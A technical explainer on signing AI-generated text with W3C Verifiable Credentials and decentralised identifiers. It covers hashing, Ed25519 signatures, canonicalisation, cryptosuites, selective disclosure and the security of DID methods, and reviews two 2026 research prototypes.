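# Signing AI outputs with W3C Verifiable Credentials and decentralised identifiers: what the proof establishes and what it does not

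## Hashes, signatures, credentials and identifiers

A digital signature on an AI output is a short value published alongside it. Anyone can use the signature to check that the output has not changed and that the holder of a particular cryptographic key signed it. The signature alone does not name the signer or describe the content. Two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) add this information. A verifiable credential is a set of claims by one issuer, secured by a cryptographic proof. For an AI output, the claims might give the text itself, the model that generated it and the date. A decentralised identifier, or DID, identifies the issuer and leads to the public key needed to check the proof. W3C developed both standards for digital identity, and its usual examples are driving licences and university degrees. Their use for AI-generated text is more recent, and the two designs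 described below are research prototypes from 2026.

### Why sign AI outputs

When people or software copy generated text, the copy usually has no record of which model wrote it, what prompt it came from, or what someone edited afterwards. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, add to the problem because one agent's output often becomes another's input.

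Egami and Hamasaki (2026), in *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content*, argue that agents which reuse AI-generated text will spread and amplify its errors, and that models trained on poor generated text will get worse. They cite an analysis by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, in which 74% of web pages newly found in April 2025 contained AI-generated content, though AI did not necessarily write the whole page. They propose attaching a signed credential when the content is generated, to record the prompt, the model, its settings and a confidence score.

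To test whether the record is useful, Egami and Hamasaki trained a small model on the outputs of three larger ones. When they used the recorded prompts to pick the output that best followed its instructions, the small model satisfied 47.30% of the requirements in a set of test prompts, against 45.45% when they picked at random. The gain is small, and a language model did the grading without any calibration. The experiment also didn't test the signatures, since nobody forged or altered anything, and the paper leaves malicious agents to future work. The result therefore supports keeping the metadata but is little evidence for signing it. Egami and Hamasaki also admit that publishers have no strong incentive to provide these records, because most of the benefit goes to whoever reuses the text.

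*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) addresses a different need. When something goes wrong in a chain of agents run by several organisations, an investigator wants to know which organisation released the exact bytes in question. An access credential issued beforehand records the agent's permissions, but it may have no connection to the text the agent later produced. The permissions can also be in order when an attacker has steered the output by planting instructions in a web page the agent read (a prompt injection). In Liu and Yu's design, the deployer runtime, which is the software of the organisation running the model, hashes and signs each output as it releases it, and the model never holds the key. This does not prevent harmful outputs, because the runtime also signs text that an attacker steered, but the signature is evidence of what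 the runtime released.

### Hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in Liu and Yu's prototype, returns 32 bytes, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same value, and a small change to the input gives an unrelated one. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Changing the last word to "cog" gives a hash that begins e4c4d8f3. W3C relies on this property in its own standards. It publishes the SHA-256 value of a vocabulary file, reproduced in PPC Land's *W3C pushes DIDs v1.1 to implementations*, so that software can confirm it has the right copy.

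Since there are infinitely many possible texts and only 2^256 possible values, different texts with the same hash must exist. Security depends on nobody being able to find them, and this comes in two strengths:

- *Second-preimage resistance*: given one text, nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same hash. This is what stops an outsider from replacing a published article with another that matches its hash. Blind search would take on the order of 2^256 attempts.
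- *Collision resistance*: nobody can feasibly find any two different texts that share a hash. The attacker is free to choose both texts here, so the search is easier, at around 2^128 attempts, or roughly 3 × 10^38. That is still far out of reach.

Collision resistance matters when an attacker can influence the text before it is signed. A dishonest publisher who found two texts with the same hash could sign the harmless one and later present the other with the same valid signature. A user who can steer a model's output is arguably in a similar position, because the runtime will sign whatever the model writes.

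A hash alone does not protect a text from tampering, because anyone who alters the text can compute a new hash and publish the two together. Even an extra space changes the hash, so signing software usually rewrites structured data into one standard form before hashing it, a step called canonicalisation.

### Signatures

A signature ties the hash to a key. The signer first generates a key pair, consisting of a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A signature scheme then has two operations:

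- Sign(private key, data) → signature
- Verify(public key, data, signature) → valid or invalid

Liu and Yu use Ed25519, a signature scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures. The signer normally signs a record that contains the output's hash. If someone changes even one character of the output, its hash no longer matches the one in the record, and updating the record to match makes the signature invalid.

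Digital signatures are useful because nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on new data without the private key. In the formal definition, called existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, the attacker knows the public key and can have the key's holder sign any number of messages of the attacker's choosing, but still cannot feasibly produce a valid signature on any other message. Liu and Yu assume a slightly stronger form, in which the attacker also cannot produce a second, different signature on a message the holder has already signed.

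The chosen-message part matters for AI systems because a person who prompts a chatbot that signs its replies is, to a large extent, choosing the messages. The guarantee still holds in this case, so no number of signed replies helps the person forge another one.

The definition covers only "new data", so it does not rule out copying. Anyone can present an old output again with its original signature, perhaps in a misleading setting, and it will still verify. The definition also specifies "without the private key", so it does not cover theft, because a thief's signatures are indistinguishable from the owner's. "Feasibly" refers to known methods and computers. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break Ed25519 but, as far as anyone knows, not SHA-256.

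### Credentials

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) describes three main roles. The issuer makes claims and creates the credential, the holder keeps it and shows it to others, and the verifier checks it. For a university degree, these are the university, the graduate and an employer. The roles fit an AI output less closely. The issuer is the organisation that publishes the text, and the verifier is a reader's software or another agent. The holder may be an archive or a website that republishes the text. There may also be no distinct holder, if the publisher puts the credential online next to the text.

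A claim is a statement that a subject has a property with a particular value, e.g. that a text's generator is the model gpt-oss-20b. The subject need not be a person, so a credential can make claims about a piece of text. The table lists the main fields and their contents in Egami and Hamasaki's sample credential.

| Field | Purpose | Sample contents |
|---|---|---|
| @context | Points to the vocabularies that define the field names | W3C's credentials vocabulary and one for proofs |
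| id | Identifies this credential | A random unique identifier |
| type | States the kind of credential | A verifiable credential for AI-generated content |
| issuer | Names the party making the claims | A DID, with the name Shusaku Egami |
| validFrom | Gives the start of validity | 10 December 2025, 01:17:04 UTC |
| credentialSubject | Holds the claims | The generated text, the prompt, the model gpt-oss-20b, a temperature of 1.0, a limit of 2,000 tokens and a confidence score |
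| proof | Holds the signature and what is needed to check it | The signing time, the purpose, a pointer to the public key, the cryptosuite and the signature value |

A cryptosuite is a named combination of canonicalisation, hash and signature algorithms; the sample uses eddsa-rdfc-2022. The sample's proof is embedded, meaning that it is in the same document as the claims. A proof can instead wrap around the whole credential, a form that *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) calls enveloping.

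The sample's generated text opens with what look like the model's working notes ("We need to write a news article"), and the signature covers those notes along with everything else. The signer also typed in the name Shusaku Egami, and the proof would verify just as well if they had typed a different name before signing. Egami and Hamasaki write that credentials of this kind confirm the creator's identity as well as the integrity of the content. They are right about integrity, but confirming identity requires evidence from outside the credential.

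### Decentralised identifiers

A verifier needs the issuer's public key and some reason to think it is the right one. If the key came only from the credential, a forger could put in a different key and sign with that. The issuer's decentralised identifier (DID) lets the verifier look up the key outside the credential.

A DID is a line of text in three parts with colons between them, such as did:web:news.example. The first part is always "did". The second names the DID method, meaning the rules for creating, finding and changing identifiers of that kind; the web method, for instance, keeps the necessary data on an ordinary web domain. The third part picks out one identifier within the method. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1*, define how a DID leads to a DID document, a small file listing public keys and the purposes for which each may serve.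 For an imaginary news site it could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "did:web:news.example",
  "verificationMethod": [{
    "id": "did:web:news.example#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:news.example",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6MkmM42vxfqZQsv4ehtTjFFxQ4sQKS2w6WR7emozFAn5cxu"
  }],
  "assertionMethod": ["did:web:news.example#key-1"]
}
```

Published documents normally also include an @context line, as credentials do. The long string is the public key, in this case the specification's sample key. Only the id at the top is required, but a document containing only an id cannot be used to check a signature.

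A verifier gets from the credential to the key as follows:

1. The proof in the credential names the key did:web:news.example#key-1.
2. The part before the # is the DID. A program called a resolver takes it, follows the rules of the DID method and returns the DID document.
3. The verifier finds the entry for key-1 and confirms that assertionMethod lists it.
4. The verifier runs the signature check with that public key.

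The third step is easy to skip. A DID document can list a key for several purposes, including authentication (proving control of the DID, as when logging in) and assertion (making claims, as a credential does). The first sample document in the DID 1.1 specification lists its key only for authentication, so if someone uses it as a template, a strict verifier will reject credentials signed with their key.

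A successful check establishes only that the signer possessed the private key matching the public key, according to the definition in *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v1* (Sabadello and Zagidulin, 2026). The DID document links that public key to the DID, and the document's controller, meaning whoever can change it, decides which keys it lists. When W3C (2022) announced the first DID standard, it compared DIDs to mobile phone numbers that people can keep when they change carriers. It promised an identifier that its controller could prove control of and keep for as long as they liked, without a central registry. How well a DID fulfils that promise depends on its method. For example, a DID hosted on a web domain lasts only as long as the domain registration.

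### The state of the standards

A W3C specification begins as a Working Draft, becomes a Candidate Recommendation when the working group wants developers to try implementing it, and ends as a Recommendation, W3C's term for a finished standard. As of early December 2026, the relevant documents have the following statuses.

| Specification | Stage | Date it reached that stage |
|---|---|---|
| DIDs v1.0 | Recommendation | 19 July 2022 |
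| Verifiable Credentials 2.0 family | Recommendation | 15 May 2025 |
| DIDs v1.1 | Candidate Recommendation | 5 March 2026 |
| Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.1 | Working Draft | 9 April 2026 |
| DID Resolution v1 | Candidate Recommendation | 6 August 2026 |

The 2.0 family consists of seven Recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. Besides the data model, they cover embedded and enveloping proofs, two sets of cryptosuites, a way to publish revocations, and the key-listing format that DID documents now build on. Two companion specifications were not included. Alkhraishi and colleagues explain that one lacked a second independent implementation, and the other depends on a signature scheme that the Internet Engineering Task Force, a separate standards body, has not yet finished.

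Version 2.1 of the data model is mostly maintenance. Herman (2026) circulated the first draft to the working group on 9 April. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Working Group Charter* (2026) rules out new normative features, except to fix serious privacy or security problems or to support the group's other new specifications, so credentials that follow 2.0 should need little change. The charter gives April 2027 as the expected date for 2.1 to replace 2.0. It lists quantum-safe cryptosuites only as a tentative item.

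The DID specifications are less settled. DIDs v1.1 cannot become a Recommendation until DID Resolution has met its own conditions, which include two independent implementations of every feature, each supporting at least two DID methods. PPC Land (2026) reported that the August publication of DID Resolution was the step v1.1 needed before it could proceed, and that DID Resolution could advance on 3 September at the earliest. It did not advance then. *Decentralized Identifier (DID) Working Group Charter extended until 28 October 2026* (Jia, 2026) announced extra time for the group to finish both specifications, but that date has also passed. Didit's *W3C DIDs Specification* (2026), a vendor's guide, still listed v1.1 as a Candidate Recommendation on 26 November, and two days later W3C published another Candidate Recommendation draft of DID Resolution.

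That November draft marks one feature, dereferencing, as "at risk", meaning that the group may still change or remove it. Dereferencing is the procedure that leads from an address like did:web:news.example#key-1 to the key itself, and every check of a DID-based signature needs some version of it. Existing software already does this, so the uncertainty is only about the wording of a common standard. Still, for a publisher who starts signing now, DIDs v1.0 and the 2.0 credentials family are safer choices than either of the newer DID documents.

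### Four separate questions

Someone who finds a valid signature on an AI output might want to know whether the data changed, whose key signed it, who or what made the content, and whether the content is true. These questions need different kinds of evidence.

If the hash function and signature scheme are sound, and the verifier has the right public key, a valid signature shows that the bytes have not changed since the signer signed them. It cannot show whether the text was altered before then, for example by an editor who rewrote half of it.

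To find out whose key signed the data, a verifier has to check the signature and look up the DID document, so the result is only as reliable as that document and the resolver that fetched it. The result identifies only a key and an identifier. The verifier needs further evidence to connect did:web:news.example to a company a reader could contact or sue, and to rule out that someone stole the key.

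The signature does not prove who or what made the content. A person can sign a model's essay as their own work, or sign their own essay with "gpt-oss-20b" in the model field, and both credentials will verify. The model field contains only the issuer's claim. In Liu and Yu's arrangement, the runtime signs outputs automatically as it releases them. This gives a reason to believe the claim, but only to someone who already trusts the organisation that runs the software.

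Verifying a credential does not establish that its claims are true, as the data model states explicitly. A model can invent a court case, its operator can sign the output in good faith, and every check will still succeed. Sporny and colleagues call the decision to rely on a claim "validation" and leave it to each verifier's own rules, which the standard does not specify.

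## Preparing and signing an AI output

Before signing an AI output, a publisher must decide what the signed data will contain, how to attach the proof, and how to turn the data into bytes for hashing. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss, because a signature that covers too little still verifies. Egami and Hamasaki's sample credential involves all three decisions, but it has some faults that a publisher should fix before reusing it.

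### Where the sample's values come from

Egami and Hamasaki designed the credential to record the answers to nine questions about a generated text, including who wrote the prompt, how the model reasoned and who has edited the text since. The printed sample is abridged and does not show who wrote the prompt or later edited the text.

The prompt is described in the most detail. Egami and Hamasaki took 1,150 prompts from ComplexBench, a test of how well models follow complicated instructions, and had GPT-5-mini divide each one into modules for the role, background, requirements, examples and output format. An agent that finds the credential can check the output against each requirement separately. GPT-5-mini may have divided some prompts incorrectly, though.

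The software calculates the confidence score by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). The sample's score is −0.4548, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.63 per token. The score measures how predictable the wording was to the model. It is not the probability that the text is true, because a model can assign high probabilities to the words of an invented quotation.

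The framework also tries to store the model's reasoning in a separate field by moving any text between the tags that some models put around their reasoning. This evidently failed in the sample, since the signed text still opens with the reasoning. It probably failed because the model, gpt-oss-20b, labels its reasoning with the word "analysis" instead of those tags.

| Field | Where the value comes from |
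|---|---|
| Generated text | Software copies the model's output |
| Prompt | Software copies the text it sent to the model; GPT-5-mini supplies the modules |
| Temperature and token limit | Software copies the settings it gave the model |
| Confidence | Software calculates it from the token probabilities |
| Validity date and signing time | The signer's clock |
| Model | The issuer's configuration |
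| Issuer's identifier (a did:web address) | The issuer's configuration |
| Issuer's name | The issuer types it in |

An honest issuer that runs the framework as intended fills in the fields this way. A verifier can't see this process, so it has only the issuer's claim for every row.

The model field is also imprecise because it points to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, without giving a version. If the repository's owner replaced the files, the same credential would lead to a different model. An issuer who runs the model locally could avoid this by adding a hash of the model file.

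### Signing the text or only its hash

The sample credential contains the full generated text, so a verifier needs only the credential and the public key, and anyone who keeps the signed credential also keeps the text. Including the full text of an article or a chatbot's answer takes a few kilobytes and is usually the better choice.

Putting the text in the credential creates two copies, one in the credential and one on the web page that people read. The signature covers only the copy in the credential, and not any headline or picture that appears only on the page. If someone edits the page, the credential still verifies, and a "verified" badge beside the article could stay there. Software that shows a badge therefore has to display the signed copy or compare the two. W3C's *Verifiable Credential Data Integrity 1.0* (2024) advises developers to trust only the data that the verifying library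 returns after a successful check.

For an image, a video or a long document, the publisher can sign a hash instead. The credential gives the file's address and, in a field called digestMultibase, its hash with a short prefix identifying the hash function. A SHA-256 hash in W3C's usual encoding begins "zQm". Issuers can add this field to any object with an id in a credential, and version 2.0 of the data model also has a relatedResource property for listing external files with their hashes. If the issuer leaves out the hash, the signature covers only the address, and whoever runs the site can replace the file without invalidating the signature.

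A signed hash keeps the credential small and lets the publisher withhold the file. Its weakness is that the file has to survive byte for byte. Common ways for this to go wrong include:

- A social media site compresses an uploaded image again. It looks the same, but nearly all of its bytes are different.
- A content management system changes straight quotation marks to curly ones.
- A text editor on Windows saves the file with different line endings.
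- A program rewrites "é", which Unicode can represent either as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent.

If a person or program changes the file without meaning to deceive anyone, the check still fails, just as it would for a forgery. Publishers should hash the file after the last conversion and keep that exact file available. Putting the text inside the credential prevents only some of these failures, because canonicalisation standardises the JSON around the text but not the text itself. A changed quotation mark or accent in the text still invalidates the proof.

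### Embedding the proof or wrapping the credential

Egami and Hamasaki describe their metadata as "enveloped" with the credential, but the sample uses an embedded proof, which follows the Data Integrity specification. An enveloping proof instead uses JOSE or COSE, two families of Internet Engineering Task Force standards.

To make a JOSE envelope, the signer encodes a short header and the credential in base64url, an alphabet of 64 characters that are safe in web addresses. The signer joins the two strings with a full stop, signs the result and adds the encoded signature after another full stop. One sample from Alkhraishi and colleagues starts with "eyJraWQi", which decodes to the start of its header. COSE works similarly but uses CBOR, a binary counterpart of JSON, and the result can be small enough for a QR code.

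The main argument for an envelope is that the verifier checks exactly the characters it received, so nobody needs to canonicalise the credential and the errors that step can cause are avoided. Many developers also already have JOSE libraries, because websites use the same format for login tokens. But people and databases can't read the credential until software decodes it, and the encoding makes it about a third longer.

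An embedded proof leaves the credential as ordinary JSON that a database can search, and makes it easy for several parties to sign the same data. W3C defines a proof set, in which the order of the signatures doesn't matter, and a proof chain, in which a later proof refers to an earlier one. A news agency could sign a generated article and a human editor could countersign it in a chain. If the editor changed the text before countersigning, the agency's proof would fail, so the editor would need to issue a new credential for the revised version.

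W3C advises that the simplest mechanism that meets the security requirements is often best. For a publisher who signs alone and doesn't need linked data (data whose terms are defined on the web), this suggests using an envelope. Egami and Hamasaki want agents to combine records from many publishers, which is a reasonable argument for embedding the proof.

### Canonicalising as JSON or as a graph

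Programs that store or forward JSON often add line breaks or reorder the fields. Embedded proofs use one of two canonicalisation methods to allow for these changes.

The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) keeps the document as JSON. It removes spaces between fields, sorts the field names and writes numbers in one standard way. A developer can read the result to see what the signature will cover.

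RDF Dataset Canonicalization (RDFC) first converts the document into a graph, meaning a list of statements that each connect a subject, a property and a value. This works because credentials use JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which the @context field points to definitions for the other field names. RDFC then sorts the statements. Longley and Sporny (2025), in *Data Integrity EdDSA Cryptosuites v1.0*, published a test credential about a former student that turns into eight statements, such as:

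```
did:example:abcdefgh  →  alumniOf  →  "The School of Examples"
```

In the real output, a full web address from the context replaces the short name alumniOf. The difficult part is handling objects with no permanent name. Egami and Hamasaki's sample gives these objects long random labels, but another program might label them differently. RDFC therefore derives new labels (c14n0, c14n1 and so on) from the structure of the graph. An attacker can design a graph that makes this step extremely slow, so software has to detect such input and stop.

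RDFC has two advantages over JCS. The signature stays valid if someone converts the credential from JSON to another format such as YAML, and it also covers the definitions of the terms. A JCS signature covers the address of the context file but not its contents, so whoever controls that file could redefine "model" without invalidating the proof. Under RDFC, the new definition would produce different statements and a different hash. With either method, software can reduce the risk by keeping a fixed local copy of the context file, as W3C recommends.

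RDFC ignores some things that people may expect a signature to protect, such as the order of items in an array. JSON-LD treats an array as an unordered set unless the context declares it to be a list. If a publisher signs a chat transcript as an array of messages without declaring it a list, someone could swap two messages and the proof would still verify, even though the swap might completely change the meaning of a reply. JCS preserves the order of arrays.

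W3C suggests JCS for applications that use only JSON, and RDFC for those that use JSON-LD and need to protect its meaning. JCS seems safer for most signed AI text because there are fewer ways for content to be left out of the hash.

### Signing with eddsa-rdfc-2022

The sample uses the eddsa-rdfc-2022 cryptosuite, which combines RDF Dataset Canonicalization (RDFC), SHA-256 hashing and Ed25519 signatures. The January 2025 draft of Longley and Sporny's specification includes a complete test case with keys and intermediate results. The hashes below come from the former student's credential.

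1. The software canonicalises the credential without any proof and hashes the result. The hash begins 51774413.
2. It collects the proof options, which are all the fields of the proof except the signature: the type, cryptosuite, signing time, purpose and pointer to the key. It gives them the same @context as the credential, canonicalises them and hashes them too. This hash begins bea7b7ac.
3. It joins the two 32-byte hashes into 64 bytes, with the hash of the proof options first.
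4. It signs those 64 bytes with the Ed25519 private key. The signature is also 64 bytes long, which is a coincidence.
5. It encodes the signature in base58-btc, an alphabet that leaves out easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and puts a "z" in front to identify the encoding. The result begins z2YwC8z3.
6. It stores this string as proofValue, adds it to the proof options and puts the completed proof in the credential.

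Written as a formula, with ‖ for joining:

```
message    = SHA-256(canonical proof options) ‖ SHA-256(canonical credential)
proofValue = "z" + base58(Sign(private key, message))
```

The signed message includes the proof options, so changing the signing time or the stated purpose afterwards invalidates the proof. The signer can still enter a false time before signing.

Joining the hashes in the wrong order produces a signature that other software will reject. Developers can catch this error with the test case, because Longley and Sporny also published its private key, which is suitable only for testing. Ed25519 always gives the same signature for the same key and message, so a correct program should reproduce the published proofValue exactly.

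If someone deletes the last letter of "The School of Examples", one of the eight statements changes and the credential's hash becomes an unrelated value. The verifier's 64 bytes still begin with bea7b7ac because the proof options are the same, but the second half no longer matches what the issuer signed, so the Ed25519 check fails. The verifier learns only that something changed, not which letter or whether the change matters.

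Longley and Sporny's second test credential, a work permit, shows that one half of the message can change without the other. It uses the same proof options as the first credential, and the first half of its message is identical, but the second half begins 03f59e5b and the signature is completely different. The first half is identical even though the two credentials list different contexts, because RDFC hashes the statements and not the list of contexts used to produce them.

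Small edits have different effects under the two canonicalisation methods:

| Edit after signing | With JCS | With RDFC |
|---|---|---|
| Change a letter of the generated text | Fails | Fails |
| Add a space inside the generated text | Fails | Fails |
| Add a space between two JSON fields | Verifies | Verifies |
| Write the temperature as 1 instead of 1.0 | Verifies | Verifies |
| Change the signing time in the proof | Fails | Fails |
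| Swap two items in an array | Fails | Verifies, unless the context declares a list |
| Change a field that the context does not define | Fails | Verifies, if the software dropped the field without an error |

### Undefined terms and the printed sample

The last row describes the most serious failure at this stage. When software converts JSON-LD to a graph, it needs a definition for each field name. JSON-LD processors were modelled on web browsers, which continue past unknown content, so by default they may drop an undefined field without reporting an error. The field remains readable in the JSON file, but the hash doesn't cover it. Processors can drop relative web addresses in the same way.

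W3C requires software to raise an error whenever this conversion loses data, which stops it from signing the credential. If a program doesn't follow this rule, the publisher gets a normal-looking signature, but anyone can change the field lost in conversion without invalidating that signature.

The sample may have this problem. Its listing shows two W3C contexts, one for credentials and one for proofs, and neither is a vocabulary for AI content. Yet the credential uses terms such as prompt, temperature and hyperParameter, and keeps the generated text in a field named value. Longley and Sporny's test credential needs an extra context just to define alumniOf. Egami and Hamasaki shortened their listing, so the actual credential may well include a third context that defines everything. If it has only those two, compliant software could not have signed it, and a signature from non-compliant software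 might not cover the article at all.

The proofValue has a clearer fault. Under eddsa-rdfc-2022 it must use base58-btc and start with "z", but the printed value starts with "U7wKOddv". The initial "U" marks a version of base64url. Changing that letter would not fix the value, because base58 has no capital "O". A strict verifier will reject the credential. The same 64-byte signature might verify in the right encoding, but the listing gives only the first few characters, which is too little to check.

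Both faults are simple to avoid. The issuer can publish a context file that defines every term, or put the definitions directly in the credential. It can also add a catch-all rule that gives any undefined term a default address, which at least keeps the term in the hash. With any of these methods, a good test is to sign a credential, change one letter in each field in turn, and confirm that verification fails every time. Running the result through someone else's verifier would catch the encoding error.

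### Choosing a cryptosuite

The name of a cryptosuite gives its signature algorithm, its canonicalisation method or special feature, and roughly the year of its proposal. The main options are:

| Cryptosuite | Canonicalisation | Can a holder hide claims? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| eddsa-rdfc-2022 | RDFC | No | Recommendation |
| eddsa-jcs-2022 | JCS | No | Recommendation |
| ecdsa-rdfc-2019 | RDFC | No | Recommendation |
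| ecdsa-jcs-2019 | JCS | No | Recommendation |
| ecdsa-sd-2023 | RDFC | Yes | Recommendation |
| bbs-2023 | RDFC | Yes | Candidate Recommendation |
| mldsa44-jcs-2024 | JCS | No | Draft |
| mldsa44-sd-2024 | RDFC | Yes | Draft |

(The table that Alkhraishi and colleagues give has "ecdsa-sd-2019", apparently a slip, since the data model's own examples use 2023.)

W3C has begun to revise these documents. It published *Data Integrity EdDSA Cryptosuites v1.1* (2026) and *Verifiable Credential Data Integrity 1.1* (2026) as Working Drafts on 16 April. A publisher starting now doesn't need to wait for the new versions.

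Quantum computers are a better reason to plan ahead. Alkhraishi and colleagues report that experts see a small but meaningful chance that, by the early 2030s, someone will break the elliptic-curve keys that EdDSA and ECDSA use. An attacker who could do this could sign new text in an old publisher's name and give it any date. CADE's *W3C publishes first draft of quantum-resistant cryptosuites for verifiable credentials* (2026) dates the first public draft of replacements to 16 June. The replacements include the mldsa44 suites in the table.

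For content that needs protection for a year or longer, W3C encourages developers to sign with several algorithms in parallel, so that the others still work if one breaks. A publisher can do this with a proof set. Since software removes the existing proofs before hashing the credential, the publisher can add a quantum-resistant proof later without invalidating the Ed25519 one. The publisher would have to add it before anyone can break the old key, because after that nobody could tell which old signatures were real.

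### Prompts, reasoning and selective disclosure

Egami and Hamasaki want publishers to reveal their prompts, but prompts often contain material that a publisher has good reason to keep private, such as a customer's email, an unpublished document or the company's standing instructions to the model. The model's reasoning may repeat parts of this material. A signature makes an accidental disclosure worse, because anyone with a copy can show that the publisher's key signed it. Nobody can later remove the prompt and keep the proof valid, because the EdDSA suites, according to Longley and Sporny, don't support selective disclosure, which lets a holder show some claims and hide others.

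The simplest solution is to leave the prompt and reasoning out of the credential. If the publisher may later need to prove what the prompt was, the credential can contain a hash of it. A plain hash is risky for short prompts, because an outsider can hash likely guesses and look for a match. Adding a long random value, called a salt, to the prompt before hashing prevents this. The publisher can later give an auditor the prompt and salt, and the auditor can confirm that they produce the signed hash.

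SD-JWT, a variant of the JOSE envelope, applies this idea to individual claims. For each claim that the holder may want to hide, the issuer hashes a salt together with the claim's name and value, and puts only the hash in the signed credential. The holder receives the salts and values separately and passes on the ones it wants to reveal. The verifier hashes these and looks for matches in the credential. In an example from Sporny and colleagues, the holder can hide a degree's type and the graduate's identifier, but the degree's name is always visible.

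Embedded proofs can let the holder reveal only some claims, using methods such as ecdsa-sd-2023 and bbs-2023. With ecdsa-sd-2023, the issuer signs the mandatory claims as a group and uses a temporary key to sign each remaining claim separately. The holder then creates a derived proof for the mandatory claims and whichever others it chooses. With bbs-2023, the holder can derive such a proof from a single signature over all the claims. BBS also stops two verifiers from working out that they saw the same credential. This is valuable for a driving licence but makes little difference for a published article, which anyone can recognise from its text.

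The text, the model's name and any label stating that the text is AI-generated should all be mandatory claims. The sample ecdsa-sd-2023 proof in the data model, once decoded, lists only the issuer as mandatory. If an AI publisher copied that setting, a website could remove the model's name or the label and still show a valid proof.

Selective disclosure also works only on whole claims, so it can hide a prompt but not just one customer's name within it. Splitting the prompt into Egami and Hamasaki's modules would help, although they don't propose this use. A publisher could then reveal the requirements and output format and hide the background, where private material is most likely to be. The issuer has to split the prompt before signing.

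Hiding some of a credential's claims protects them only partly. A holder has to keep the full credential and produce reduced versions of it, and when a credential is attached to a web page, nobody does this unless the publisher takes on the role. A verifier who receives a hidden claim can pass it to others, and the generated text may reveal much of the prompt anyway. Hiding the instructions also conflicts with the purpose of the record, because an agent then can't check whether the text followed them.

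## Choosing an issuer identifier and tying it to a real name

Anyone who can change a publisher's DID document can add their own key and sign text in the publisher's name without stealing the publisher's private key. When choosing a DID method, a publisher should therefore ask who can change the keys and who would notice a change. Readers can't tell from even a well-protected DID which person or company is behind it, so the publisher also has to connect it to a real name.

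### Four kinds of DID method

| | did:key | did:web | did:webvh | Ledger-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Generate a key pair and encode the public key | Put a file on a website | Put a signed log on a website | Register the DID on a ledger, usually with a signed transaction |
| Look up | Decode the key from the DID | Download the file | Download the log and check every entry | Read the ledger |
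| Change the keys | Impossible | Edit the file | Add a signed entry | Submit a signed transaction |
| Deactivate | Impossible | Delete the file | Add an entry marking the DID as deactivated | Submit a transaction |
| Who can change the keys? | Nobody | Anyone who controls the file, the server or the domain | Holders of the update keys | Holders of the authorised keys, or anyone able to rewrite the ledger |
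| Who would notice? | No change is possible | Someone who kept an earlier copy | Anyone who checks the log, with some exceptions | Anyone who reads the ledger's history |

A did:key identifier is the public key with a prefix, such as did:key:z6MkmM42vxfqZQsv4ehtTjFFxQ4sQKS2w6WR7emozFAn5cxu. The resolver expands the key into a DID document without contacting anyone. The W3C Credentials Community Group describes this as the simplest possible implementation of a DID method. No hosting company can interfere with the identifier, but the publisher can't replace the key, so if someone steals it, the only remedy is to create a new DID.

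People disagreed about this limitation before did:key existed. In a 2018 mailing-list discussion of identifiers that are themselves keys, Manu Sporny, an editor of the DID standard, objected that they would be vulnerable to key theft. Sabadello (2018) replied that they could be useful in some situations but perhaps shouldn't be called DIDs. *The did:key Method v0.7* presents the method as suitable for uses such as a single, short-lived interaction. The European Commission's blockchain project, EBSI, requires did:key for private individuals but, according to its *DID Method for Natural Persons*, allows it for organisations only if they need neither formal accreditation nor key rotation. A publisher that expects people to check its articles years later should choose a different method.

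A did:web identifier is a web address in another form. For did:web:news.example, the resolver downloads https://news.example/.well-known/did.json. The publisher can change its keys by editing this file, and the DID stays the same. The method's specification has no rules about who may edit the file. The W3C Credentials Community Group leaves access control to each implementation and suggests managing the file with git, a version control system, to record changes.

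### Who controls did:web:ease112.github.io

Egami and Hamasaki's sample credential names did:web:ease112.github.io as its issuer and #key-1 in that DID's document as its key. The domain github.io belongs to GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, and ease112 is the name of an account there. GitHub publishes files from the account's repository as a website, and a resolver looks for did.json on that site. Several parties could replace the key:

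- *The account holder* can do it with one edit. So can anyone who has write access to the repository, including automated programs.
- *Anyone who takes over the account* has the same power, for example after stealing a password or an access token. If the holder renames or deletes the account, someone else may later be able to register the name ease112 and receive the web address with it.
- *GitHub* runs the servers and could change the file, whether by its own choice, under a court order or because of an intruder. It could also suspend the account, and then nobody could look up the key.
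- *Whoever can subvert the domain or its certificates* could send resolvers to a different server. The domain name system (DNS) tells a resolver where the site is, and a certificate confirms that it has reached the right one. An attacker who changed github.io's DNS records could usually obtain a valid certificate too.

Account takeover is probably the most realistic threat here, since GitHub protects its domain more carefully than most people protect their passwords. For a small publisher with its own domain, a stolen login at its domain registrar would be just as serious.

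The repository's git history might reveal a change, but a resolver downloads only the current file. An intruder could add a key, wait until a particular verifier had accepted a forged article, and then restore the old file. An attack through DNS would leave no trace in the repository. According to OpenVTC's *did:webvh*, a guide to a more secure method, plain did:web offers no way to detect a changed document. That is true for a resolver, but a publisher that regularly compares the live file with a saved copy would catch many changes.

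Trust over IP's *DID WebS Method Task Force* calls did:web "fundamentally flawed" because it depends on DNS and on a file on a web server. The group was promoting a rival method, and its criticism applies to websites generally. Someone who reads an article on news.example already relies on the same domain and certificates, so checking the signature there with did:web adds little risk. The problem is greater for someone who finds a copy of the article five years later, because they depend on whoever controls the domain at that time.

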